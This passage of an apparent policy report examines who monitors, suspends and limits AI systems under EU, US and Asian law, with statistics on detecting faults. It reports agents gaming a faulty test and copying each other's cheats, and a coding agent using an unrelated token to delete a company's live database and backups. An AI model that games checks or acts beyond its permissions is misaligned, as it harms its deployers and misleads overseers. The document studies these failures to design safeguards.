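Under Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. A night-shift clerk who can see the alarm but isn't allowed to switch anything off lacks the necessary authority. The deployer must also make sure that input data are relevant and representative, so far as it controls them, and in a closed loop it must do this continually.

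The Act requires deployers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", with a minimum of six months. That minimum is long for some loops and short for others. Six months of logs from an agent that acts every 15 minutes cover more than 17,000 cycles. But a borrower may take two years to default, and a bank that deleted its logs after six months could no longer connect the default to the decision that contributed to it. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a deployer whose vendor keeps the logs needs a contractual right to them.

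The Act treats banks and other financial institutions as having fulfilled their monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. For the credit loop, much of what monitoring requires in practice therefore comes from banking regulation.

A deployer must stop using the system when it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may present a risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. Article 79 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) limits "risk" to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a feedback loop that only loses the deployer money would probably not count.

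Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the firm that has to suspend the system also decides whether the condition for suspending it is met. The deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes, and the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding risks that the instructions leave out. The trigger is also vague by the standard of the allocation table, which requires an observable event. Two managers can look at the same rising default rate and disagree in good faith about whether it gives them "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk. The duty also covers only the deployer's own use, so if one bank suspends a faulty credit model, twenty other banks may keep using it until the provider or an authority intervenes.

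After a serious incident, the deployer must "immediately" inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* reports that the Commission's draft guidance considers a provider unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. This is close to giving one party a duty and having a backup take over after a deadline, but it applies only to reporting. The Act has no similar rule for when a provider fails to disable a dangerous system.

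### Must deployers carry out the provider's oversight measures?

Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap in this arrangement. Providers must specify oversight measures for deployers, but deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". They read Article 26(5) as requiring only passive observation, plus suspension if a risk arises. They also think deployers' general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms. If they are right, a provider could satisfy Article 14 with a monitoring plan that no deployer carries out.

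The wording of Article 26, however, mostly suggests that deployers must implement the oversight measures indicated by the provider. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system in accordance with its instructions. Article 13(3)(d) requires those instructions to include the oversight measures, so following the instructions should include implementing them. Deployers must also do this "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6", and paragraph 3 preserves their freedom to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom would make little sense if deployers did not have to implement the measures.

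Article 14 supports the same reading. It requires that oversight "shall be ensured" through measures the provider builds into the system, measures left to the deployer, or both. If a provider relies entirely on measures left to the deployer, and the deployer may ignore them, oversight is not ensured.

The sceptical view still has some support. No sentence in Article 26 explicitly requires deployers to implement the provider's measures. Paragraph 3 is a saving clause, which protects existing rights and duties and doesn't normally create new ones. The word "appropriate" in paragraph 1 lets a deployer argue that an expensive measure is out of proportion to its use of the system. It is therefore defensible to argue that the duty doesn't clearly cover complex mechanisms, but claiming that deployers need not implement the measures at all goes too far.

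No court is likely to settle this soon, since the duties don't start before December 2027. In the meantime, a provider can remove most of the doubt by writing specific instructions. For example, it could tell a bank to compare default rates with the forecast every month and to suspend automatic approvals if the two differ by more than three percentage points. It would then be clear whether the bank had complied, whereas an instruction to "monitor for drift" is hard to enforce. Under paragraph 3, the bank could still decide which department does the comparison.

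### What the provider has to do after release

Providers must monitor a system for as long as it is in use. Article 72, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires them to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on its performance, in proportion to the risks. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. Each provider also needs a written monitoring plan. An annotated edition of *Article 72* gives the Commission's deadline for guidance and a template as 2 September 2027, three months before the duties of providers of Annex III systems begin.

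Recital 155 of the EU AI Act comes closest to describing the loop between two sellers' pricing rules. It says providers should analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems, "where relevant", and links monitoring to systems that continue learning after release. Article 15(4) names feedback loops, but treats them as a matter of how such systems learn. Recital 155 also excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces from monitoring, so a provider of policing software may never see the records that would reveal a loop between patrols and recorded crime.

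A provider's duties when a problem arises depend on whether its system breaches the Act. Under Article 20, in the European Commission's edition, a provider with reason to consider that its system is "not in conformity with this Regulation" must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The deployer's duty to suspend use depends on risk. If a system meets every requirement but falls into a harmful loop with a rival's system, the deployer must suspend its use. The provider must immediately investigate, together with the deployer that reported the risk, and inform the authorities, but it could argue that Article 20 doesn't oblige it to disable a compliant system for its other customers. An authority might reply that a system prone to such loops isn't robust enough to comply.

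Article 73, in the European Commission's edition, sets the reporting deadlines. The usual limit is 15 days from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits a week to tell the provider may use up half of the provider's time. After a death, the limit is 10 days. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a two-day limit applies to widespread infringements and to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that lacks information can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

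Article 73 also affects repairs. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers dealing with a runaway loop would naturally change a threshold to see whether the problem goes away, but the provider must inform the authorities before they do so. The provider would do well to save an unaltered copy of the faulty version and its data before anyone starts work.

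### When the authorities step in

When an authority suspects that a system presents a risk, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 79 allows the authority to require corrective action, including withdrawal or recall, from the "operator", the Act's collective term for providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, Article 82 lets the authority require measures that remove the risk.

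The Act defines recall to include "disabling the use" of a system, so an authority can order a firm to disable one that is already running. Perez notes that no public authority has any power over the stop button that Article 14 requires. Separately, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model that underlies AI systems to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

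Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties on high-risk systems start much later. Until then, a provider can't be in breach of Article 14, so an authority can find fewer breaches. The Act's prohibitions, such as the one on social scoring, and most of its transparency rules are already in force.

The official steps can help control a slow loop, but their deadlines are too long for a fast one. Suppose a provider reports an incident on day 15, the authority orders a correction seven days later, and the provider takes its full 15 working days. The fault would then have had 43 days to run. In that time, a credit model that the bank retrains every month would have gone through one or two cycles, and an agent that acts every 15 minutes would have gone through more than 4,000.

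In a related criticism, Perez points out that the only order the Act sets among the firms is the order in which they notify one another, and that no provision requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. A deployer can suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority, all on time, while an agent's scheduled tasks keep running on someone else's server.

The Commission could clear up several of these points. At the start of 2026 it promised a series of guidelines for that year, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists one on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and the Commission also planned guidance on responsibilities along the value chain. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission has published *Guidelines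 on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), but these cover only disclosure duties such as labelling deepfakes. Its guidelines on which systems are high-risk came out as a draft in May 2026, after what Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* calls "various delays".

### The United States: reports, reviews and a bill

American law has no equivalent of this sequence. Perez finds that Congress has created no regime for stopping AI systems, and that state laws mostly require firms to make reports, assessments or disclosures. When the US government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used an export-control directive.

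Colorado's current AI law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It entitles a consumer who suffers an adverse outcome to request human review of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Such reviews may help the consumer, but they do little to stop a feedback loop. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and 50 of them ask for a review. Even if all 50 get their loans, the lender has no repayment data on the other 950, and its next model will be trained without that data. The reviews would help more if the lender had to count the reversals and look for a pattern in them.

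California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority. Neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it power to interrupt the model. A deployer that notices the same behaviour has no duty under these provisions.

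The closest thing to a federal standard is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary unless a contract requires a firm to follow it. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system to be "in place and applied".

A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would go further. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, and the House referred it to a subcommittee. According to Perez, it would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend an identified pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after a defined incident. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

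The four measures have very different side effects. Shutting down a model to stop one retailer's runaway agent would cut off every other customer, while suspending that pattern of use might leave them unaffected. The bill also requires the developer to preserve the model's weights and operating data, which would help investigators. But it applies only after an incident, and it sets no expiry date for orders or conditions for restarting. It also covers only halting by developers, so it would leave the deployer's part in halting, and the other three duties, largely unchanged.

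### Korea, China and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that firms adopt a shutdown function, so an agency might order a firm to activate one that nobody was required to build. Perez adds that the power would be hard to use in an emergency because so many agencies hold it and no institution organises its use.

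A second Korean law, the Framework Act on AI, has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to manage risks over a system's whole life and to monitor and respond to safety accidents. "Operator" covers both firms that develop and provide AI and firms that use it in their own products or services. Using a single term avoids arguments about who counts as a provider, but it leaves two operators in the same supply chain to decide between themselves who monitors what. The minister can order a firm to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

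China assigns these duties to the provider. Under its 2023 rules for generative AI services, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem through measures "such as model optimization training". Few other AI laws state a legal duty to recalibrate so directly. Rules from 2026 on human-like chatbots require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to store the records. If a provider refuses to make corrections, regulators can order the service suspended.

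Giving several duties to one firm avoids gaps in responsibility between firms. This works well when the provider runs the service itself, but less well when the fault lies in how a customer has connected the model to its own stock or accounts. Perez observes that the Chinese rules serve to control information. A feedback loop that ordered far too much stock might not trigger the rules, because it might never produce illegal content or a security threat.

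According to Perez, Vietnam assigns responsibility for stopping AI systems more completely than any other country. Under a law in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall, whether or not the firm has failed to act. As in the American bill, they can use this power only after an incident, when the harm has already begun.

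### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, both Korean laws, the two Chinese sets of rules, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. California's requirement is unusual because it applies to individual customers, while the system keeps running for everyone else. If a customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours, and the customer must then stop using the system.

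The figure of seven out of 40 understates how common such rules are. Thirteen of the 40 entries are state laws on companion chatbots, all aimed at the same problem, and another twelve are international texts, standards and company policies, many of them voluntary by design. If the chatbot laws count as one entry, the share rises to seven out of 28. All seven are among the 16 entries for national and regional instruments. Perez also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, and some of those laws include powers to suspend a system.

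Only three of the seven (the EU Act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law) are aimed at a system in operation. The others suspend a service or end a licence. None provides for stopping an agent in several places at once, although its model, program and tools may run on different firms' servers. None sets the order in which firms should carry out a shutdown, or specifies who may authorise a restart and on what evidence. The Chinese chatbot rules' only provision for preserving evidence is a duty to store records.

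Outsiders also have little influence over whether a system is stopped. In the EU, a person affected by a high-risk system can demand an explanation from the deployer and complain to an authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Yet an outsider, Eisen, worked out the two booksellers' pricing rules, and none of the seven laws would have required either seller to listen to him.

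None of the forty instruments requires firms that share a deployment to cooperate in stopping it. The EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. The parties can choose to add who shuts down which component, in what order, and who confirms that it has stopped.

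## Who should monitor, and what each firm can see

EU law requires both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk AI system to monitor it, but does not specify which signals each should watch. A firm can only watch what it has data on, so the first step in dividing the work is to find out which data each firm has.

Suppose a vendor supplies fifty online retailers with an AI agent that decides refund requests. The agent runs on another company's language model. Each retailer receives 200 requests a week, and the agent normally gets 2% of them wrong. The agent is part of a feedback loop, because customers who learn which explanations earn a refund will reuse and share them.

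### Who has the data

| Signal | Refund example | Who has it | What keeps it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customers' messages and order records | Retailer; vendor and model developer while processing them | Privacy law; confidentiality promises |
| Outputs | The agent's reasoning and decisions | Vendor and model developer; retailer sees the decisions | Trade secrets; cost of storage |
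| Actions | Refunds paid, emails sent | Retailer in its own accounts; vendor as tool calls | Logs scattered over several firms' servers |
| Outcomes | Whether the refund was justified | Retailer, often weeks later | Cost of checking; no routine for reporting back |
| Patterns across customers | The same mistake at thirty retailers | Vendor; model developer across many vendors | Confidentiality between competing customers |

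The model developer can see requests from every vendor that uses its servers, but it doesn't know whether a refund was justified. If it has published the model's weights for download, it may see nothing. The retailer can find out whether a refund was justified, but only for its own 200 cases a week. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar split among data on how firms integrate a model, how people use the resulting applications, and the incidents and impacts that follow.

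Privacy limits how much of this data firms can share. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a firm can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may block sharing too. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper about giving cyber defenders preferential access to powerful models, notes that developers also have a commercial incentive to offer less monitoring or data retention than their rivals, because customers may prefer it. There is also good reason to limit monitoring, because the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that overly broad monitoring could enable surveillance of legitimate research and user activity.

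Outcomes are often the hardest data to get. In live systems, the correct answers tend to be late, expensive or missing, according to research that Rao and colleagues reviewed. A retailer may discover a fraudulent refund only when the same customer tries again. If it turns down an honest customer, that customer may shop elsewhere, and the retailer may never learn of its mistake.

Deployers also have trouble seeing what developers do. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and ordinary access to the models were generally not enough to verify that a provider was serving the model it had evaluated. A retailer whose error rate suddenly jumps therefore can't rule out a recent change to the model, unless its contract entitles it to notice of such changes.

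### Why fifty retailers can find a fault sooner than one

Suppose a fault raises the agent's error rate from 2% to 3%. One retailer would see six wrong decisions a week instead of four, which could easily be chance. The number of cases it needs before it can tell the difference is approximately

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ the raised one. The figure 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm (in a one-sided test, which looks only for increases), and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.03, n is about 1,400. That takes one retailer seven weeks. Fifty retailers have 10,000 cases a week between them, so the vendor could detect the same rise in about a day if they all reported their results.

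This works only if the fault is common to the retailers and they report outcomes to the vendor. If the fault affects only some of them, the healthy results dilute it:

| Retailers affected | One affected retailer, alone | All fifty pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 weeks | 1 day |
| 10 | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 7 weeks | Nearly 6 years |

With ten retailers affected, the pooled error rate rises only to 2.2%. If the vendor looked at those ten separately, it could detect the fault in five days from their 2,000 cases a week, but it doesn't know which ten to look at. It can split the results by software version, region or product type, but this produces more false alarms, because twenty tests at the 5% level will on average produce one by chance. A fault at a single retailer, such as a badly configured returns policy, is almost impossible to detect in the pooled results. Retailers therefore have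 to keep monitoring their own results even if the vendor monitors everybody's.

Pooling also doesn't make outcomes known any sooner. If it takes 30 days to learn whether a refund was justified, the vendor needs 31 days instead of one. Pooling does let retailers split the cost of checking cases. At $10 each, 1,400 cases cost $14,000, or $280 for each of fifty retailers.

Anthropic's experience shows that a large pool isn't enough. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began reporting worse answers from its Claude models in early August 2025, but Anthropic at first found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August and then found three infrastructure bugs. In a passage Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic adds that its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers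 from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so users described very different symptoms. The model had not changed. Anthropic had the dilution problem from the table even with far more data than any refund vendor would have.

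Privacy is less of an obstacle to detecting a rise in errors than to finding its cause. To detect the rise, the vendor needs only two numbers from each retailer: how many decisions were checked and how many were found wrong. It doesn't need any customer's name or message. More detailed summaries can also leave out the underlying text. Anthropic's tool Anthropic Insights, for example, gives outside researchers descriptions of clusters of conversations and the number in each, but never the conversations. To find the cause, though, an engineer will usually need to read some of the individual cases.

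### A running alarm, and who should set it

The calculation above is for a single test. A vendor that repeated it every day would get about 18 false alarms a year, since each test has a 5% chance of one. Quality engineers use a running total instead, called a CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"):

S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + x − k), with an alert when S rises above h

Here x is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. The allowance k lies between the normal error rate and the rate worth detecting. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the most efficient k is about 0.0247. Each wrong decision then adds 0.9753 to S, and each correct one subtracts 0.0247 until S reaches zero. At an error rate of 2%, S tends to fall back towards zero. At 3%, it rises by an average of about 0.0053 per case until it passes h.

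A low h gives earlier warnings and more false ones. A standard approximation gives these averages, if S is at zero when the fault begins:

| h | Cases between false alarms | Cases to detect a rise to 3% | One retailer | Fifty retailers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,100 | 600 | False alarm every 15 weeks; detection in 3 weeks | False alarm every 2 days; detection in 10 hours |
| 8 | 14,000 | 1,100 | False alarm every 16 months; detection in 6 weeks | False alarm every 10 days; detection in 19 hours |
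| 12 | 83,000 | 1,900 | False alarm every 8 years; detection in 9 weeks | False alarm every 8 weeks; detection in 31 hours |

A threshold that suits one retailer would produce too many false alarms in the pool, where cases arrive fifty times as fast. The vendor can set a much higher threshold h and will still detect the fault sooner than any retailer could.

The best h depends on how much false alarms and wrong decisions cost. Suppose that investigating a false alarm costs $2,000, and that the error rate rises to 3% about once a year. Lowering h from 8 to 5 would give a single retailer about 2.7 more false alarms a year, costing $5,300, and prevent about five wrong decisions. This is worthwhile only if a wrong decision costs more than about $1,000. Few wrong refunds cost that much, but a missed tumour costs far more, so a hospital using the same alarm should set h lower.

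The firm that bears the loss from wrong decisions should therefore choose h. A vendor that pays for investigations but not for wrong refunds will set h too high. The vendor has the data to calculate a table like the one above, though, and should give it to the retailers before they choose. Where most of the loss falls on outsiders, such as patients or loan applicants, a regulator could set the longest acceptable detection time and leave the firms to calculate h from it.

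### When to interrupt an agent

A CUSUM on outcomes can't detect a problem until outcomes arrive, and an agent that works through hundreds of steps can go wrong long before then. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a running score to the agent's steps instead. They ran a small coding agent on 300 software bugs and used 180 of the runs to learn warning signs, such as repeating an action that had already failed. During a new run, the score starts at 1, rises at each step that shows a warning sign and falls at each step that doesn't. The monitor stops the agent when the score reaches 100.

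In the other 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. This saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), which is worthwhile if a wrongly stopped run only needs a second attempt. But the monitor missed 69 failures, and because only 22 runs would have succeeded, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 33%.

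The settings also make the monitor slow. A step with a warning sign multiplies the score by about 1.07, so the score can't reach 100 before step 73. Any other step multiplies it by about 0.77, and the score can keep shrinking because it has no floor, unlike a CUSUM, which can't fall below zero. An agent that worked well for 50 steps and then went wrong would have to show warning signs for roughly 280 steps in a row before the monitor stopped it. Someone supervising long runs would want to restart the score from time to time.

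It also matters which step the monitor identifies as the cause of a failure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, analysed 83 failed runs of an agent on simulated banking tasks. In 78 of them, the agent had taken a wrong action or left out a required one. The first such mistake came a median of four required steps before the final failure, and as many as 26. A supervisor who looks only at the end of the run will often miss the original mistake and see only a consequence of it.

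Agents also became less likely to follow corrections as a run went on. The researchers gave agents a written diagnosis and let them try again, in 173 reruns across banking, retail and airline tasks. Right after receiving the diagnosis, 99% were following its instructions, but this fell to 71% by the fifth tool call and to less than half by the thirteenth. Repeating the correction during the run helped, but Zhao's group warns that intervening too often can derail a task that was going well. Whoever corrects an agent should therefore keep watching it afterwards.

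Both methods require a record of every step, and many deployers may not get one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions with its visible reasoning, and another six provided a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users hit their usage limit. For many agents aimed at businesses, the researchers could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. They also found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in.

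The Index relies on what companies disclose publicly. The researchers invited corrections from the companies, but 23% responded, and only four out of 30 gave substantive comments. Business customers may get more information under contract, and some products have probably improved since. Still, a retailer can't assume that step-by-step records come with the product and should ask for them before signing.

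### Cheating that spreads between agents

A supervisor who examines each agent separately can miss faults even with complete records, because some faults develop only when agents see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that just returned the answer the test required.

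When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures overstate the effect of one cheat. In a more controlled comparison, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Adding one accepted cheat to a record with none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. The main model's 44% rate is probably due in large part to a sentence telling agents that a submission counts as accepted when it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat.

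Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and submissions carried no label showing whether they had been accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, a loop gain of about 1.4 per round. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%.

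Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. They could still see a working method in the rejected code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help, and recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

These results come from one kind of task, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But the experiments show that a model developer can test an agent alone, find little cheating and still miss what it will do in a team. The firm that runs the shared record is much better placed to notice,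 so it should monitor the record.

### Faults between agents of different firms

When agents belong to different firms, there may be no shared record to monitor. Srinivasan, on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes a chain in which one company's agent hands a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third's, and the harm comes from a combination that no person chose. The deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, add that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event was an earlier tool call, and that another firm may control the logs.

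A firm often can't tell that it is dealing with an agent. In the Index, only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers that a website could check. Six used browser signatures resembling Google Chrome's, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

The platform where the agents interact is often best placed to spot a feedback loop. In the case of the $23 million book, Amazon had both sellers' prices and could have flagged any book priced above $1,000. A model developer may also serve both sides, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. But to see the loop, the developer would have to connect two customers' traffic, which might break its confidentiality promises.

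A firm can also test for a loop without seeing anyone else's logs. If bordeebook had kept its price fixed for a few days, profnath's price would have adjusted once more and then stopped rising, revealing the connection. A retailer with thousands of products could freeze the prices of a random few for a day and check whether rivals' prices for those products move differently from their other prices. The test works best when the other firm reacts quickly, and it may cost a few sales.

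To trace such faults, Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. Each entry would record which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Technical standards for such logs are emerging, but firms have little reason to adopt them together without a legal mandate. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the logs can become a form of surveillance. They suggest layered audit trails that show each party only the part it is entitled to see, with different retention periods for routine data and evidence. A bank could then learn which agent altered a payment without reading the customer's whole conversation.

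### A minimum monitoring agreement

The vendor and each retailer could put the following table in their contract for the refund agent. The times are examples, and each must leave somebody enough time to act before harm occurs.

| Signal | Who measures it | Frequency | Recipient | Time to acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of refund requests | Retailer | Daily | Vendor's monitoring team | 1 working day |
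| Refunds paid and failed tool calls, against preset levels | Vendor | Every 5 minutes | Retailer's duty manager | 10 minutes |
| Decisions checked and decisions found wrong, by software version | Retailer | Daily | Vendor's monitoring team | 1 working day |
| CUSUM alert on the pooled error rate | Vendor | Daily | All fifty retailers | 4 hours |
| Planned changes to the model, instructions or tools | Vendor, with notice from the model developer | Before each release | Retailer's system owner | Before the release goes live |
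| Suspected loop with another firm's system | Whoever notices it | At once | Vendor's engineer and retailer's duty manager | 1 hour |

The retailers report errors daily because weekly reports could add up to a week to a detection that would otherwise take one day. They include the software version so that the vendor can tell a faulty release from a working one. The vendor may ask for individual cases only after an alert, and only as many as its engineers need to find the cause. A missing report should also count as an alert, because a retailer that has stopped checking its refunds would otherwise look like one with no errors.

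## Setting limits in advance: AI agents and algorithmic trading

Some faults do all their damage before a monitor can raise an alarm, and only a limit set in advance can contain them. Builders of AI agents can choose from several kinds of limit, but they sometimes leave them out or attach them to the wrong part of the loop. Stock markets have dealt with the same problem for longer, and their rules for automated trading put separate limits on the trading firm, its broker and the exchange.

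### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a login credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and deleting them took nine seconds.

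Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars for which the rental firms no longer had bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), so the "significant data loss" listed in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) turned out to be temporary.

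The two companies describe the token differently. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and writes that every Railway token gives access to everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment. This one covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both companies may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works but apparently not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains would need access to the live project, and might still have been able to delete its database.

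The agent also had written instructions against destructive commands. The rule, as the agent later quoted it, covered commands to Git, a program that tracks changes to code, but the deletion went through Railway's interface. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the instruction didn't stop the command.

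### Which firm could have set the missing limit

| Firm | Limit it could have set | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | Train the model to ask before deleting anything | Makes a deletion less likely but can't rule it out |
| Cursor (system provider) | Hold risky commands until the user approves them | Has to recognise a deletion inside an ordinary web request |
| Railway (tool provider) | Delay deletions; issue tokens for one kind of operation | Doesn't know which deletions the customer wants |
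| PocketOS (deployer) | Keep live tokens away from the agent; keep a backup with another company | Has to know what each token can do |

Railway was in the best position to prevent this loss. Every delete command passes through its servers, whichever agent or program sends it, so one safeguard there protects all its customers. Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but this did not apply when a program sent the same command directly. Railway has since extended the delay to direct commands and to backups.

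Such a delay changes the result of the timing test, because it raises the time to harm from nine seconds to 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and would have had almost two days to spare. The delay helps a company less if it closes at weekends, since a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 5 p.m. on Sunday. Such a company might want a 96-hour delay.

PocketOS would still have reason to keep a backup with another company even if Railway's delay worked perfectly. That backup would also protect against faults at Railway itself, and a Railway token couldn't delete it.

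Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. A prompt to type "DELETE" may stop a careless person, but an agent can type the word too. The request has to go somewhere the agent can't access, such as the founder's phone. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

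### What each kind of limit can stop

A cap on the number of steps would not have saved the database, because the deletion took only one. Other faults do their damage over many actions. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the computer had required approval after the first 100 deletions, nearly all the files would have survived. The limit would have to count files rather than commands, because one command can delete thousands.

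| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum steps | Endless repetition | One disastrous step |
| Budget | Runaway spending | Cheap actions that do harm |
| Timeout | Runs that hang or drag on | Harm done quickly |
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the task | Harm that the task's own permissions allow |
| Approval gate | Actions on a list of risky ones | Actions nobody thought to list |

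Steps and money need separate limits because the cost of a run can grow much faster than its length. As Bolin's description of Codex made clear, the program sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If the first prompt contains c tokens and each step adds t more, the total input after n steps is

T(n) = c × n + t × n(n − 1) / 2

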